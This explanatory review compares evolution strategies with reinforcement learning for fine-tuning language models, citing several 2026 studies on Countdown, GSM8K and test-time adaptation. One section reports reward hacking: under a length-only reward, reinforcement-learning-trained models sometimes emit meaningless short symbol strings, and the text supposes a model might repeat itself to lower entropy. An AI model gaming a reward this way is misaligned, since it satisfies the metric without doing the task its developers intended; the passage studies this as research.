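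Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, across several models and tasks, that the original model can improve even when every copy is worse than it. For example, random changes might lower one copy's score by 9 points and another's by 11. The adjusted scores are then +1 and −1, so the model moves towards the first copy's changes and away from the second's. Averaging over many copies cancels much of the harmful randomness and keeps the useful direction.

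The lottery used for block-catchers cannot do this, because the next generation consists of the mutated copies. An evolution strategy also has no separate lines of descent in which an unused memory gate could survive or disappear. So findings about neutral mutations in Markov Brains don't transfer directly to evolution strategies.

Qiu and colleagues tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950. Averaged over seven models, accuracy rose by 36.4 percentage points with the evolution strategy and by 21.4 with the best reinforcement learning method.

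Evolution strategies have a smaller advantage over reinforcement learning in other work. In Sun, Wang and colleagues' *DART-ES* (2026), the basic evolution strategy averaged 72.07% on GSM8K, slightly below reinforcement learning's 73.26%. A version that gives more weight to difficult problems reached 73.53%. Another 2026 paper reports a serious side effect in its title, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*.

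### Which method exploits a bad reward?

Qiu and colleagues also trained a model to give short answers, with a reward that depended only on length. If the shortest correct answer to a question was "Red", any three characters earned the maximum reward. With reinforcement learning and little or no drift penalty, the model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. A stronger penalty prevented this. With the evolution strategy, the model did not produce such strings even without a penalty, and it reached similar or higher rewards while its behaviour changed less.

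Their explanation is that an evolution strategy doesn't look for a single network with a high score. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) writes its objective as

maximise E[R(θ + σε)],

the average reward R of the networks around θ, where σ is the size of the random changes. If a trick works only with very particular weights, most of the nearby copies score badly, and the average stays low.

This is plausible but unproven, and the evidence comes from one task with four runs per setting. Averaging also does not protect against a trick that survives small changes to the weights. If a model lowers its entropy by repeating itself, nearly all the copies might do the same, and an evolution strategy would then reward the repetition just as reinforcement learning does.

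### The missing experiment

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have used an evolution strategy to train a language model on a task score plus a bonus based on the model's internal signals. Qiu and colleagues suggested using confidence as a reward in future work, and several later papers use similar methods, but not this combination.

In *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies*, Hao, Duan and colleagues (2026) make randomly changed copies of a model and reward answers that match the most common one, but they update the central model with gradients. For a model with 0.6 billion weights, average accuracy on nine tests rose from 28.1% to 37.0%. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses an evolution strategy to make a model's statements about its own knowledge match its answers. The method compares two outputs and doesn't use the model's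 internal states.

Evolution strategies have used internal measures of image classifiers as the whole fitness, rather than as one part of it. *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes* (2024) adapted a classifier to corrupted images without labels. Selecting for low entropy alone made the classifier less accurate than leaving it unchanged. Selecting instead for activations with the expected statistics raised accuracy from 55.5% to 63.4%. Like the 2024 method, *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) combines entropy with activation statistics.

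Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on its own confidence, which worked because different answers from the same network have different levels of confidence. Qiu and colleagues later claimed that reinforcement learning can't train a model on internal behaviour such as confidence, because it varies the answers and not the network. Their claim holds for properties that are the same for every answer, such as how modular the wiring is. A reward for modularity would give all the answers in a group the same score, and subtracting the average would reduce every score to zero. The copies in an evolution strategy have different weights, so their modularity scores could differ.

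An evolution strategy could also use measures that have no gradient, such as R, because it needs only the measure's value for each copy. But R would still be hard to estimate in a network as large as a language model.
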